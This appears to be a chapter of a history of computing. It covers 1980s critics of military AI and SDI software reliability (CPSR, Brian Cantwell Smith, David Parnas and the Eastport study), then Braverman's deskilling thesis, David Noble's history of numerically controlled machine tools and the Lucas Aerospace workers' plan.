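Severo Ornstein had worked on SAGE, the computer system that the US Air Force built to defend against bombers. By 1981 he was at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where computer scientists could work without seeking DARPA's money. That October he and some colleagues started an electronic mailing list for people worried about nuclear war. Researchers and students from Stanford joined them, and in June 1982 the group chose the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). They registered it as a nonprofit in March 1983, two weeks before Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative.

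CPSR modeled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members used their standing as doctors to oppose nuclear war. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes how this raised the question of what computer scientists could say with special authority. Lucy Suchman, a founding member, asked whether they should object to military computing because it was wrong or because it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, strongly favored technical arguments about what computers cannot do.

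Smith's choice had advantages. CPSR did not ask its members to share a political outlook, and a technical argument could attract people who had no objection to weapons as such, including the SDI critic David Parnas. But if someone built a reliable automated weapon, the technical argument would fail and CPSR would need the moral argument that Smith had set aside.

Making technical arguments also took some courage, since many CPSR members' employers and universities depended on military contracts. Members at PARC were fairly safe, as their managers neither supported nor threatened them. Elsewhere, some members lost professional opportunities because of their opposition, and the organizers of a major computer conference refused CPSR a booth.

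### The argument from unforeseen situations

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published their case against Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. They wrote another version for a computing journal, which Computers and People (1985) reprinted. Their main argument has four steps:

1. Every computer system responds appropriately only to a limited range of situations.
2. Using AI does not remove this limit.
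3. War produces situations that nobody foresaw.
4. People should therefore not use AI systems to make decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

The critics were applying the reliability objection to AI. DARPA accepted that war brings unforeseen situations, since its radar story was about an unforeseen tactic. It also accepted that existing computers handle such situations badly. The two sides disagreed about whether AI would do better. DARPA promised machines that would adapt to "unanticipated enemy behavior", while the critics thought that AI systems, like all others, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations".

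With DARPA's remedy, an expert system, the operators in the radar story might have needed only hours, instead of days, to add a rule about planes that split up. But they would still have had to lose the four planes to learn that the rule was missing. An army can accept that kind of failure in one radar, but if a computer wrongly decides that a nuclear attack has begun, there may be no chance to correct the rule afterward.

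People also misjudge situations they did not expect. The critics' argument does not show that people make fewer mistakes than machines, so it does not establish that a person should always decide. The summary in Computers and People instead describes these as "situations where neither humans nor machines can actually be reliable". On that reading, the remedy is to avoid weapons that leave only minutes for a decision, which is a task for diplomats more than for programmers. When there is more time, people do have one advantage, because they can notice that something is odd and ask someone else.

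The argument was much stronger against automated missile defense than against DARPA's three projects. A pilot's associate that only gave advice would leave decisions to the pilot, and a reconnaissance vehicle could get lost without causing a catastrophe. Battle management was a harder case, because a commander with no time to check a machine's plan might follow it. Smith went on to ask what it means to call a program correct, a question that became important in the dispute over missile defense.

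### Killer robots and the direction of research

CPSR's members also had objections that did not depend on the reliability argument. They said DARPA's program would lead to "killer robots". The Army's vehicle was officially for reconnaissance, but they expected it to become a robot tank. They asked who would write its rules for opening fire, and whether it would recognize friendly soldiers, or women and children in its path.

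These questions combine two objections. The first is about reliability, whether a machine can recognize a child, which tests could in principle answer. The second is about delegation, whether a machine should decide to kill anyone, however accurately it identifies people. Weizenbaum would have answered no to both.

DARPA's own planners had written about autonomous attack missions, so the critics had grounds for raising the possibility, even though the program's supporters could reply that Strategic Computing was developing technology and that any weapons would need separate decisions later.

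Ornstein, Smith and Suchman also objected to how DARPA meant to direct research. They compared computer science in the 1980s with atomic physics in the 1940s, as a field about 25 years old that had become critical to weapons. DARPA proposed to tie the research it funded closely to military needs instead of letting researchers follow their own course. This objection concerns who chooses the research questions, so it would apply even if the machines worked perfectly.

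Beusmans and Wieckert later gave it some historical support in *Computing, research, and war* (1989). They wrote that the military had paid for most American AI research since the late 1950s but had connected that research to specific products only in the 1980s. They wanted computer scientists to discuss military work openly, not to refuse all of it, and in 1987 they taught an undergraduate course on the subject at the University of California, Irvine. One student admitted having had no idea how much computing mattered to the military.

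CPSR's members distrusted Cooper more than Kahn, largely because of his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about missile defense. Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked whether the president would have time to decide before an automated system fired at Soviet missiles. Cooper called the question hypothetical and grew irritated as they pressed him. Biden said he did not want the program "in the hands of a man like you". The critics did not know that Cooper privately opposed SDI because he thought it would not work. He had moved as many of DARPA's missile defense projects as he could into the new SDI office to get rid of them.

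Roland and Shiman find that CPSR's opposition raised the program's credibility in the Pentagon, which its members can't have wanted. Officers also saw walking war machines in DARPA's plans, but they liked the idea. The talk of killer robots probably contributed more to this effect than the reliability argument did, because anyone who warned that DARPA was about to build autonomous killing machines was also implying that it could, which many computer scientists doubted. Roland and Shiman give the finding in a single sentence and don't show that it changed any decision.

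### The case for the program

In 1984 the reporter Lloyd Schwartz described how Pentagon officials were defending the program to Congress. They said people and computers would work as "collaborators in the control of complex weapon systems". This partly answered the fear of autonomous weapons, because collaborators share decisions, but it did not fit DARPA's hopes for vehicles without human control.

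Mark Stefik, an AI researcher who also worked at PARC, made the case for the program to other computer scientists in *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985). He called the plan ambitious and perhaps too tightly scheduled, with some problems of definition, but "basically sound". Finn and DuPont report that supporters like him saw an opportunity to change computer science for generations. Their case was strongest for the lower layers of the program, because faster chips and better networks would be useful even if no one ever built an autonomous tank.

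The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, set up a task force to study military uses of the new technology. Joshua Lederberg, the geneticist who had reviewed Weizenbaum's book, chaired the task force. Its report, *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), strongly endorsed DARPA's choice of three specific problems to drive the research. It also warned against assuming that anyone knew how to give a vehicle adequate vision, or how to get a computer to follow a pilot's ordinary speech or make sense of a changing battle.

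According to the task force, a laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and 10,000 items of data, and take a day to respond. A system on which lives depended might need 10,000 rules and 10 million items, and have to respond within one second. Expert systems had until recently cost about $1,000 per rule, so the rules alone would cost about $10 million.

Lederberg's group shared Weizenbaum's worry that many programs were already too complex for any one person to understand. It proposed more AI as the remedy, suggesting that expert systems might translate finished code back into a form that people could read and check, and so help answer critics of unmanageable software. The idea was reasonable, but the translation would show only what a program did, not whether its designers had foreseen the right situations.

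### Brooks and Everett

Two members of Lederberg's task force disagreed with the plan, though neither opposed military computing. They explained why in letters to him, which the Board printed as an appendix. Robert Everett was president of the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit engineering company, and had played a key part in building SAGE. Frederick Brooks headed the computer science department at the University of North Carolina and had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers.

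Everett wrote in March 1984 that he doubted a thousandfold increase in computing power would help much. SAGE had run air defense with less than 0.1 million instructions per second, which was tiny even by 1984 standards. He thought the military lacked an understanding of its own problems, and he called the idea that AI might solve problems people did not understand "both unreasonable and dangerous".

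Everett also thought DARPA was trying to automate the wrong jobs. Commanders already had computers, but these had mostly added technicians to the staff without removing anyone. He wanted to begin with the most numerous and least expert people, who did routine work that machines could take over. He would keep enough people to improvise, since peacetime procedures often fail in war. This is close to the CPSR argument, but he drew it from his experience of military operations and used it to argue for more automation of a modest kind.

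Brooks supported him in May. He wrote that after a year of study, the task force had found only two or three expert systems in real use. He believed that AI research had paid for itself through by-products such as time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, but that its results on AI itself were "disappointingly meagre". He worried less about wasted money than about "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not yet ready to be solved.

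The two men judged DARPA's three applications as follows.

| Application | Brooks | Everett |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Very doubtful; machine vision was too far behind for anyone to plan a credible route to success | Try a two-man tank first; autonomous aircraft were more promising |
| Pilot's associate | A sound idea; put a modest version into real planes early and improve it from experience | Make it part of the aircraft, so that the plane behaves like a well-trained horse |
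| Naval battle management | A poor choice; the commander's mind should be the last thing to replace | Replace routine staff work first |

Brooks and Everett called for systems with a limited task and early trials under real conditions. Brooks's advice on the pilot's associate was especially practical because it would have exposed mistakes while they were still cheap to fix. He objected to choosing applications before researchers had the science to build them. Like Kahn, he did not oppose ambitious research, and he praised the work on chips and infrastructure.

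Their letters came too late to change much. Contracts were already going out when they wrote, and the Board's report did not appear until December 1984. Roland and Shiman note that the two men had little power to shape the program and did not try to stop it. After about 1990 the government folded Strategic Computing into a wider effort on supercomputers and networks, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology.

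### From nuclear war to civil liberties

CPSR grew through the 1980s and peaked in 1988–89, with 21 chapters and about 3,100 members. By then its local groups also worked on many subjects besides weapons, including workplace computing, and it later held America's first conference on participatory design. One of its successes concerned the FBI's national crime database. CPSR argued that the records were too unreliable and might wrongly flag innocent people. Its president, Eric Roberts, later said that the FBI had publicly credited CPSR's 1988 report when it dropped a plan to track people who had not been charged with a crime. The reliability argument could evidently persuade an agency, at least about a single feature that it could easily give up.

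The end of the Cold War removed much of CPSR's original purpose. Foundation grants dried up, and in 1989 the organization faced what Roberts called its worst financial crisis. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group that defended freedom and privacy online, gave CPSR $275,000, the largest donation in its history, to be used only for work on civil liberties.

Finn and DuPont think the money probably saved CPSR, but it also changed what members did. CPSR's Washington office, under Marc Rotenberg, lobbied officials and worked on privacy law. Terry Winograd, who wrote the blocks program that Lighthill admired and later became president of CPSR, complained in 1991 that lawyers were producing most of the arguments and that his own technical knowledge had little bearing on them. He suggested splitting the organization in two. Ornstein agreed that computer scientists had no special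 authority on most of these issues. Both men were applying the rule the founders chose in 1982, that members should speak on what they knew as professionals.

Finn and DuPont see a larger change in CPSR, from limiting computers to promoting them. In the 1990s CPSR argued that a national computer network could revitalize communities, and that better privacy technology would strengthen the economy. The shift was incomplete, since CPSR still opposed some uses of computers in its privacy work. One result of that work was the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which CPSR helped to start in 1994 with Rotenberg as its head. CPSR had only about 1,800 members by 1995 and lasted until 2013.

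## Missile defense software that could not be tested

CPSR's members had warned that computers fail in situations nobody foresaw. A defender of automated weapons could reply that programmers should prove their programs correct before anyone relies on them, and the Defense Department was spending millions of dollars on methods for doing so. Brian Cantwell Smith addressed this argument in a paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, part of a congress that opened in Budapest on June 28, 1985. David Parnas resigned the same day from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Smith explained what a proof of correctness leaves out, and Parnas argued that nothing could make up for what was missing in the case of missile defense.

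### The moon over Greenland

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, the American early warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report because the system was new, relations with Moscow were not especially tense, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not expected. An attempt to override the alarm failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

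To work out whether a proof could have prevented the alarm, Smith distinguished the world itself from three things that designers produce:

- The *model* is a simplified picture of the world. Roughly speaking, the model at Thule had missiles in it but no moon.
- The *specification* states, in the model's terms, what the program should achieve. For a milk delivery service, it might be one delivery to each store by the shortest route.
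- The *program* gives the steps, such as driving four blocks north and turning right.

A proof of correctness shows that any machine obeying the program will satisfy the specification, but not that the model behind the specification matches the world. A proof for the Thule program would have confirmed that it reported missiles whenever the radar received certain echoes, but the program would still have reported missiles when those echoes came from the moon.

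A specification can also fail to capture what its author wants. Suppose someone asks for a program that finds two numbers whose product is a given number. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The author wanted 2 and 7, so he adds that neither number may be 1, and the program returns −1 and −14. Both times, the program meets its specification. Smith wanted computer scientists to call proofs that a program meets its specification proofs of "relative consistency" rather than "correctness", since they compare one formal description with another. He still thought these proofs useful, because people who try to write one have to spell out their model and often find mistakes in the process.

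The mistake about 14 is easy to spot, but most specifications leave out far more. A refrigerator buyer can specify the temperature, price and volume, but would not think to rule out a refrigerator that flings things across the kitchen when the door opens. Buyers and manufacturers fill such gaps with common sense, which programs lacked.

Programmers usually find the gaps by putting a program into real use and fixing what goes wrong, but missile defense software would get that test only in a nuclear war. Smith thought simulation could not replace it, because programmers build simulations from models too. If the Thule designers had simulated the sky in 1960, they would probably have left out the moon. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, later came to a similar view. The blogger egdaylight quotes her as writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

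Smith's argument applies to every program, so it can't show that missile defense is especially unsafe. He accepted that designers can model some things fairly well, such as warehouse stocks and airliners' flight paths. He also applied the argument to people, who reason from partial models too. He suggested treaties that would slow weapons down. To show that missile defense software was especially untrustworthy, someone had to examine the tasks it would perform.

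### Why Parnas did not trust the software

Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, was well placed to do so. The New York Times (1985) reported that he had helped develop the battle computer program for the Navy's A-7 fighter-bomber, was still a Navy consultant, and had no objection to developing weapons in general. He made up his mind about SDI after the panel's first meeting. In his resignation letter, now in the Reagan Library's *CHRON September 1985 (3)* folder, he warned the Pentagon that it would struggle to find unbiased experts because SDI offered them money and fascinating puzzles, both of which he admitted he liked.

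He sent eight short essays with the letter, and a computing journal reprinted the essays that December. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) first explains why software is less reliable than other engineering products. In most machines a small change in conditions causes a small change in behavior, so engineers can test a machine under a range of conditions and predict how it will behave in between. A program can behave quite differently after a tiny change, and a large program has too many possible states to test them all. Computer chips also have many states, but manufacturers build them from many copies of small parts that they can test completely.

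According to Parnas, programmers get usable software by trial and error. They spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it, and release it when new errors turn up slowly enough. He listed six features of missile defense that would rule this out or make it much harder.

| Feature | Consequence for the software |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows in advance what the enemy's warheads and decoys will look like | Programmers have to guess, and the enemy can prove them wrong on the day |
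| Nobody knows which computers, weapons and communication links will survive the attack | Known methods of coping with breakdowns work only when breakdowns are rare, predictable and independent of one another |
| Nobody can test the system under realistic conditions | Its users can have little confidence in it, since bugs appear in battle even after realistic tests |
| The war lasts about 30 minutes | Nobody can repair the program, as Navy programmers did when they flew to ships by helicopter |
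| Calculations have fixed deadlines, but their number depends on the attack | Programmers can't plan for the worst case |
| Many kinds of weapons and sensors have their own software, which changes separately | The whole would be larger than any earlier system and harder to change correctly |

Parnas argued mainly that the system's targets were unknown, that it could not be tested, and that there would be no time to repair it. In a 1985 debate at MIT, he said his argument did not depend on the size of the program. He wanted Americans to be as confident in the system as drivers are that their cars will start.

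Parnas made two claims. The first was that nobody could know whether the software would work. His six features support this claim well, especially the fact that the enemy would be trying to defeat the program. The second was that nobody could build it. He wrote that he could not do it even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change that. His evidence included a project he had led for the Navy, which asked him in 1977 to rewrite one of its programs using the best academic methods. The work was supposed to take two to four years but was still going on in 1985. He concluded that the methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and that good design depended on experience with similar systems, which nobody had for missile defense. This is good evidence that the job would be very hard, but a prediction that nobody will ever manage it is much easier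 to get wrong.

### AI, automatic programming and proof

Some people hoped that new techniques would solve the problem. Parnas devoted an essay to each of three candidates, beginning with AI, a term he said people used in two ways. The first was for any use of computers on problems that had previously required human intelligence. Parnas had seen excellent work of this kind, but found that each solution was specific to its problem. The second was for writing down specialists' rules of thumb, as the builders of expert systems did. He considered this dangerous because programmers add a rule whenever the existing ones fail, until nobody can predict what the program will do.

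DARPA had counted the ease of adding rules as an advantage, but adding rules later is little help to a program that must work the first time. Missile defense also lacked experts to question. Parnas asked whether anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. A program that learned from examples would not need an expert, but there were no examples of a Soviet attack to learn from.

With automatic programming, people would write only the specification, and the computer would produce the program. Parnas said that computer scientists had promised automatic programming since the 1940s, when the term meant that a machine would punch the holes in paper tape. Since then, it had usually meant using a slightly more convenient programming language than the current one. Better languages had made software more reliable, but people also made mistakes in specifications.

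His third candidate was program verification, the kind of proof Smith discussed. Every proof Parnas had seen covered a program of well under 500 lines, while Smith cited the official estimate of at least 10 million lines for SDI. Parnas added that long proofs often contain mistakes, and that nobody knew how to prove that a program would still work after unpredictable damage to its computers.

Better tools might overcome the limits on the size and accuracy of proofs, but they would not supply a trustworthy specification, which both verification and automatic programming require. In missile defense, nobody could write one without knowing what the enemy would do. Unlike Parnas, McCarthy supported SDI, but he did not count on these techniques either. He wrote in his notes for a debate, *sdi debate* (1987), that SDI needed neither AI nor automatic verification, though both might help.

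### A looser design

The panel that Parnas had left agreed with much of his criticism but proposed a different kind of system. In its report to the head of SDI, *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the Eastport Study Group said that any software of that size would contain errors, and it did not think AI, automatic programming or verification would be enough on its own. It also criticized the companies that had drawn up the first designs for planning the sensors and weapons first and treating the computing as an addition costing less than 5 percent of the total. The group judged that these designs required excessively sophisticated software and could not be adequately tested.

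The group blamed the way the parts depended on one another. One possible design kept a shared record of every missile and warhead, so that each weapon could act on complete information. The group preferred loosely coordinated clusters of satellites that would fight mostly on their own. Sometimes two satellites would shoot at the same missile, but the group estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 percent. In return, the software would be simpler, and engineers could test a small part of the system and infer how the whole would perform.

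The group pointed out that nobody had ever tested America's nuclear missiles in a full-scale war either. If a type of missile reaches its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 800 out of 1,000 to do so, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. The group wanted missile defense to be predictable from small tests in the same way.

Richard Lipton of Princeton, a member of the group and a former student of Parnas's, took the idea further in a debate at Stanford on December 19, 1985. A member of CPSR described the debate in Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), an electronic newsletter. Lipton agreed with many of Parnas's criticisms of the earlier designs and suggested having no central battle management. Each satellite would have its own sensors, weapons and computers, and different companies could write the software, so that one company's error would not disable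 them all.

Parnas answered that the satellites would still form one system, whatever Lipton called it, and that the task was too hard for them to do without sharing information. He also questioned whether the layers of the defense, which would attack missiles at successive stages of their flight, would fail independently. If three layers each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing completely, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But if any trick that defeats one layer also defeats the others, the chance is still 1 in 10.

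Another speaker, the physicist Richard Garwin, described such a trick, in which an attacker makes warheads look like decoys instead of making decoys look like warheads. Lipton's plan to use several companies would not help much against this, because they would all depend on the same guesses about Soviet decoys.

The Eastport group's reply answers part of Parnas's argument. A looser design makes the software smaller and less fragile, and gives engineers something they can test, but they still wouldn't know what an attack would look like. The group wanted extensive simulation, including simulated attacks on the working system, but every simulated attack would be based on someone's model of the enemy. The comparison with nuclear missiles also overlooks that an attacker can disguise the warheads a defense must hit, while a city can't disguise itself as a missile approaches.

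### "We can build it"

CPSR had sponsored the MIT debate earlier in 1985. Parnas and Weizenbaum argued against two members of the Eastport group, Charles Seitz and its chairman, Danny Cohen. Bowyer reports in *Video Review* that Weizenbaum also argued that nobody can write software for a system without knowing in advance what it must do. This was an objection about reliability, whereas he usually argued that people should keep certain tasks for themselves. Seitz proposed a hierarchy, like an army's chain of command, in which each part could be built and tested separately.

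Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, sums up the exchange as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". He thinks Parnas won because Seitz did not explain how to check that the finished system met its requirements. That seems a fair verdict on the debate, although the Eastport group's written report did address testing.

Frederick Brooks, who had called DARPA's naval battle management project a poor choice, thought that programmers could build the software for SDI. McCarthy wrote in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. Both opinions count against Parnas's claim that nobody could do the job, and Brooks's carries weight because he had managed very large software projects. But Parnas's argument did not rest on a law of computer science. He said that programmers would lack information about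 the enemy, and without it they could not know whether even an excellent program would work. Brooks described a related difficulty in his essay *No Silver Bullet*, where he wrote that programmers have to deal with a great deal of arbitrary complexity that comes from human institutions and their systems. An enemy's weapons are an extreme case of this complexity.

### A defense that need not be perfect

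Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president of AT&T's Bell Laboratories, told the Senate in December 1985 that critics were demanding perfect software, when a large system could compensate for errors (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). He pointed to the telephone network, which was more reliable than its parts. Parnas answered that people used the telephone network constantly and that no enemy was trying to make it fail. Cohen's comparison with the space shuttle, made at MIT, had a similar weakness. Parnas said that NASA could postpone a launch, but the president could not ask the Soviet Union to postpone a war.

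Buchsbaum was right that a useful system need not be perfect, but Parnas's argument applies to imperfect systems too, because the government would still need some way of knowing how well they would work. If nobody can tell whether a defense will stop 90 percent of the warheads or none of them, the government can't rely on it even for a modest purpose.

The purpose of SDI was also in dispute. In his 1983 speech Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and announced research to begin to eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles. Bowyer notes that Parnas judged SDI by the first statement and Seitz by the second. The Eastport group did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect. It thought their main value would be to make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. It hoped that by 2000 to 2010 a defense could be good enough that the United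 States would no longer need to depend solely on the threat of retaliation.

This reply changes the goal from protecting people to deterring an attack, and for deterrence the lack of a test matters less. Soviet planners could not test the system either, and might hesitate to attack if they even suspected it would work. Parnas answered at Stanford that the United States would never trust the software and so would keep its missiles, while the Soviet Union would have to act as if the defense worked, with bad results for America. The obvious Soviet response would be to build more missiles. This forecast is plausible, but it is political, and Parnas's knowledge of software gave him no special authority to make it.

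Some of Parnas's colleagues told him privately that nobody could build the software but that the program should continue because it would pay for good research. He doubted that it was honest to take public money on those terms. He also argued that the Pentagon chose research badly, because most of the officials who made the decisions had neither done successful research nor built large systems. If the research was worthwhile, he wrote, scientists and engineers should manage it as a separate program, without pretending that it would produce a missile defense.

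## Automation as an employer's choice: machine tools and the Lucas plan

Parnas and the members of CPSR asked whether machines would work as promised, while another group of critics, mostly on the left and concerned with factories, asked who had chosen the machines and for what purpose. To argue convincingly that the design of these machines was a choice, the second group needed a case in which employers could have had a different machine.

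### Planning a job and doing it

Harry Braverman, an American socialist who trained as a coppersmith and later worked in publishing, supplied the theory in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He started from the fact that an employer buys workers' time and then has to get work out of them. Skilled workers who plan their own jobs can also set their own pace. Around 1900 the engineer Frederick Taylor advised managers to find out what skilled workers knew, write it down, and hand back detailed instructions. Planning then happens in an office, and workers on the shop floor only carry out the plan.

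This separation also cuts the wage bill. Suppose a part takes ten hours to make and only two of those hours need skill. Skilled people earn $10 an hour and unskilled people $5. If a machinist does the whole job, the labor costs $100. If a planner does the two skilled hours and an unskilled worker does the rest, it costs $60.

Braverman thought employers chose machines for the same reasons. A machine that gets its instructions from the office does not need a skilled operator, so the worker loses both skill and control. He called this the degradation of work, and later writers called it deskilling.

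The book gave rise to a school of research known as labor process theory, according to *Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital*, a scholarly retrospective. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) reports that critics accused him of nostalgia for craft work, a charge he had tried to answer in his introduction. A more serious objection is that managers who want to deskill their workers may fail.

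### Two ways to automate a machine tool

David Noble, a historian at MIT, wrote a detailed history of automatic machine tools in *Social choice in machine design* (1979), which he later expanded into *Forces of Production* (1984).

A machine tool, such as a lathe or milling machine, cuts a block of metal into shape. Traditionally a machinist steered it with cranks and levers, judging the cut by eye, ear and touch. Factories used these machines to make small batches, so an automatic version had to switch easily from one part to another. Engineers solved this by having the machine follow instructions on a tape. They could adapt the controls from wartime gun-aiming equipment, but getting the instructions onto the tape was harder.

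General Electric (GE), a smaller company called Gisholt and a few others developed *record-playback* in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part while a recorder stored the machine's movements on magnetic tape. The machine then played back the tape to make identical parts.

*Numerical control* took the machinist out of this process:

1. A programmer turns the engineering drawing into a mathematical description of the part.
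2. The programmer works out the path of the cutting tool along up to five axes, which are the directions in which the tool or the metal can move or turn.
3. The programmer breaks the path into hundreds or thousands of instructions and puts them on tape as a numerical code.
4. The machine's controls convert the code into electrical signals that move the tool.

Record-playback copies the machinist's skill, while numerical control relies on the skill of a programmer, who usually works in an office.

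### Why numerical control won

John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, thought of numerical control and sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949. MIT engineers did most of the research and demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952. By 1959 the military had spent at least $62 million on the technology.

Industry was slow to take an interest. Until 1953 only one company, the machine-tool builder Giddings and Lewis, put in much of its own money. In 1955 the Air Force agreed to pay for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories, at a time when the only complete one was in the MIT laboratory. Other builders then joined in. The Air Force also promoted a programming language called APT, which could describe very complex parts but needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Noble thought this held back simpler languages for a decade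 and kept small firms out.

He acknowledged good practical reasons for the choice. New aircraft had parts that machines could cut only by moving along four or five axes at once. Record-playback could not do this, because a machinist can't record a cut that nobody can make by hand. Numerical control was also expected to bring bigger savings on templates and on the devices that hold the metal in place.

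These reasons explain why aircraft companies needed numerical control, but not why small shops with simpler parts never got record-playback. Record-playback was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, the same as numerical control, and needed no programmer. Giddings and Lewis bought Gisholt and shelved Gisholt's record-playback system. GE sold a popular tape control that could still record a machinist's movements, but soon stopped mentioning this feature in the manuals.

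Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control to record-playback because they wanted control over the work. Machinists could restrict output by working below full speed, a practice called pacing. In 1946 they had led the biggest strike in GE's history, and GE's engineers began their automation project soon afterward. One visitor to a demonstration of record-playback asked for something "that will do what we say, not what we do". A GE engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left control of speeds and output to the machinist. Numerical control gave that control to management, he said, "and why shouldn't we have it?"

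Managers may have wanted control simply because it would save money. Noble denied that this was their only reason, pointing out that companies rarely checked afterward whether the machines had paid for themselves. That shows they were careless about costs, but not that they valued control for its own sake.

Hamilton (1997) studied four British projects of the mid-1950s to build automatic controls for machine tools. The expected market failed to appear, and the firms abandoned all four. This supports Noble's claim that numerical control depended on the US Air Force's money. But it also suggests that employers' wish to control workers was not enough to create a market, because British employers faced strong unions too and did not buy the equipment.

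### What happened to the machinists' skill

Noble criticized Braverman for assuming that numerical control would deskill machinists as managers intended. Tools wear down, castings vary and programs contain mistakes, so somebody has to watch the cut and adjust it. Many manufacturers put unskilled people on the new machines, then realized their mistake and raised the grade of the job. Operators also continued to hold down the pace of work. In some shops they set the speed dials to 70 or 80 percent of the programmed rate, and some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 percent.

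Managers still decided who could change the programs. Noble asked two managers in Connecticut why the operators didn't write their own. They gave several technical reasons, and after he had answered each one, one of them admitted that they did not want the operators to do it. At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers often locked the controls. Noble wrote that this lowered quality, and that a programming error on the night shift could stop a machine until morning. At Kongsberg in Norway, where the union had a say in new systems, operators of the same types of machine routinely edited the programs.

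The Kongsberg comparison is Noble's best evidence that employers had a choice, but it weakens his case about design. If the same machine can support skilled work in Norway and restrict it in Massachusetts, how people use a machine may matter more than which machine engineers chose to build. Record-playback would have made it harder for managers to take programming away from machinists, but a strong union could evidently keep that work for them without record-playback.

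*Forces of Production* had a "distinctly polarized reception", according to the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble*. In a new preface to the book, Noble (2011) said that MIT had fired him for writing it. The journalist James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired its history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers. In an exchange of letters, Fallows and B. Kuttner, the president of a Michigan company called Computer Tool and Die Systems, both questioned the emphasis on deskilling. Kuttner wrote that big aerospace plants had fewer than 10 percent of the numerically controlled machines, and that most were in small shops, where the technology had the opposite effect. His company had an interest in the matter, but this is one of the more useful objections, since Noble had studied mainly large firms with military contracts and strong unions.

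*Automation and skill* (Adler, 1987) reached a similar conclusion. It reviewed several schools of thought and found that recent studies from several countries seemed to show that automation worked best when it enhanced human skills instead of replacing them. Adler wanted to count broader responsibility as a kind of skill. *Automation and Skill* (Adler and Borys, 1989) reviewed three generations of research on numerical control, which included evidence that skills were upgraded as well as lost.

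These studies refute the claim that automation always deskills, but they are consistent with much of Noble's argument. Adler was describing what effective automation requires, and the managers at Lynn locked the controls even though doing so reduced output.

### The Lucas plan

Industry had already rejected the alternative machine that Noble described. In Britain, a group of workers tried to propose alternatives early enough for them to be adopted.

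Lucas Aerospace made aircraft equipment, about half of it for military customers. Rai (2016), in *The Lucas Aerospace Plan*, counts 18,000 workers in 17 factories, divided among 13 trade unions. Shop stewards, the unions' elected workplace representatives, had formed a joint committee across the sites. As the company cut jobs, they asked Tony Benn, the Labour government's industry minister, about nationalising it. Benn suggested that they write their own business plan.

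The committee spent about two years on the plan. *The Lucas Plan*, an account on a workers' control website, describes how the stewards consulted academics and workers' representatives at every plant, and revived medical and other useful products that the company had dropped in favor of military work. They also looked for ways of organizing production that would free workers instead of subordinating them to machines. MayDay Rooms' *Lucas Plan* reports more than 150 product ideas, with an analysis of the market and the workers' skills. The ideas included wind turbines and hybrid power packs, which combine an engine with batteries. The Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee's *Corporate Plan* (1976) aimed to protect jobs and make things useful to the community.

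Mike Cooley, a design engineer and one of the plan's leading authors, explained the thinking behind it in *Architect or Bee?* (1980). The title comes from Karl Marx, who wrote that even the worst architect differs from the best bee by imagining a building before putting it up. Cooley feared that computers would leave workers, like bees, carrying out tasks without planning them. According to *Strange affair of man with the machine*, a tribute to him, he distinguished "auto-mation", in which a system takes over the worker's judgment, from "infor-mation", in which it informs that judgment.

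The Lucas workers proposed telechiric machines, which work in dangerous places such as mines while a person controls them from a distance. The machine supplies strength and protection, and the operator decides what to do from moment to moment. Telechiric machines therefore depend on the worker's judgment throughout the job, while record-playback needs it only when the machinist makes the first copy of a part.

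Lucas's management rejected the plan, and trade union officials attacked it. Mc Loughlin, in *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry*, notes that the left wing of the Labour Party praised the stewards, who had accused the company of seeking defense orders at the expense of civilian products. But the government and unions could not put enough pressure on the company, according to MayDay Rooms, and Lucas never carried out the plan. Lucas dismissed Cooley in 1981. Lowry (2020) records that Cooley became founding director of the Greater London Enterprise Board, a public investment agency, and in 1987 founding chairman of the journal *AI & Society*.

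The plan showed that engineers and machinists could think of other products, but not that those products would have made enough money to save the jobs. Other companies have since sold wind turbines and hybrid engines in large numbers, so the ideas were sound, but Lucas may not have been able to sell such products at a profit in 1976. Noble thought such plans also needed a change in who held power. He wrote in 2011 that alternative technologies reflect changes in social relations rather than cause them.

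### When automation pays the firm but not the economy

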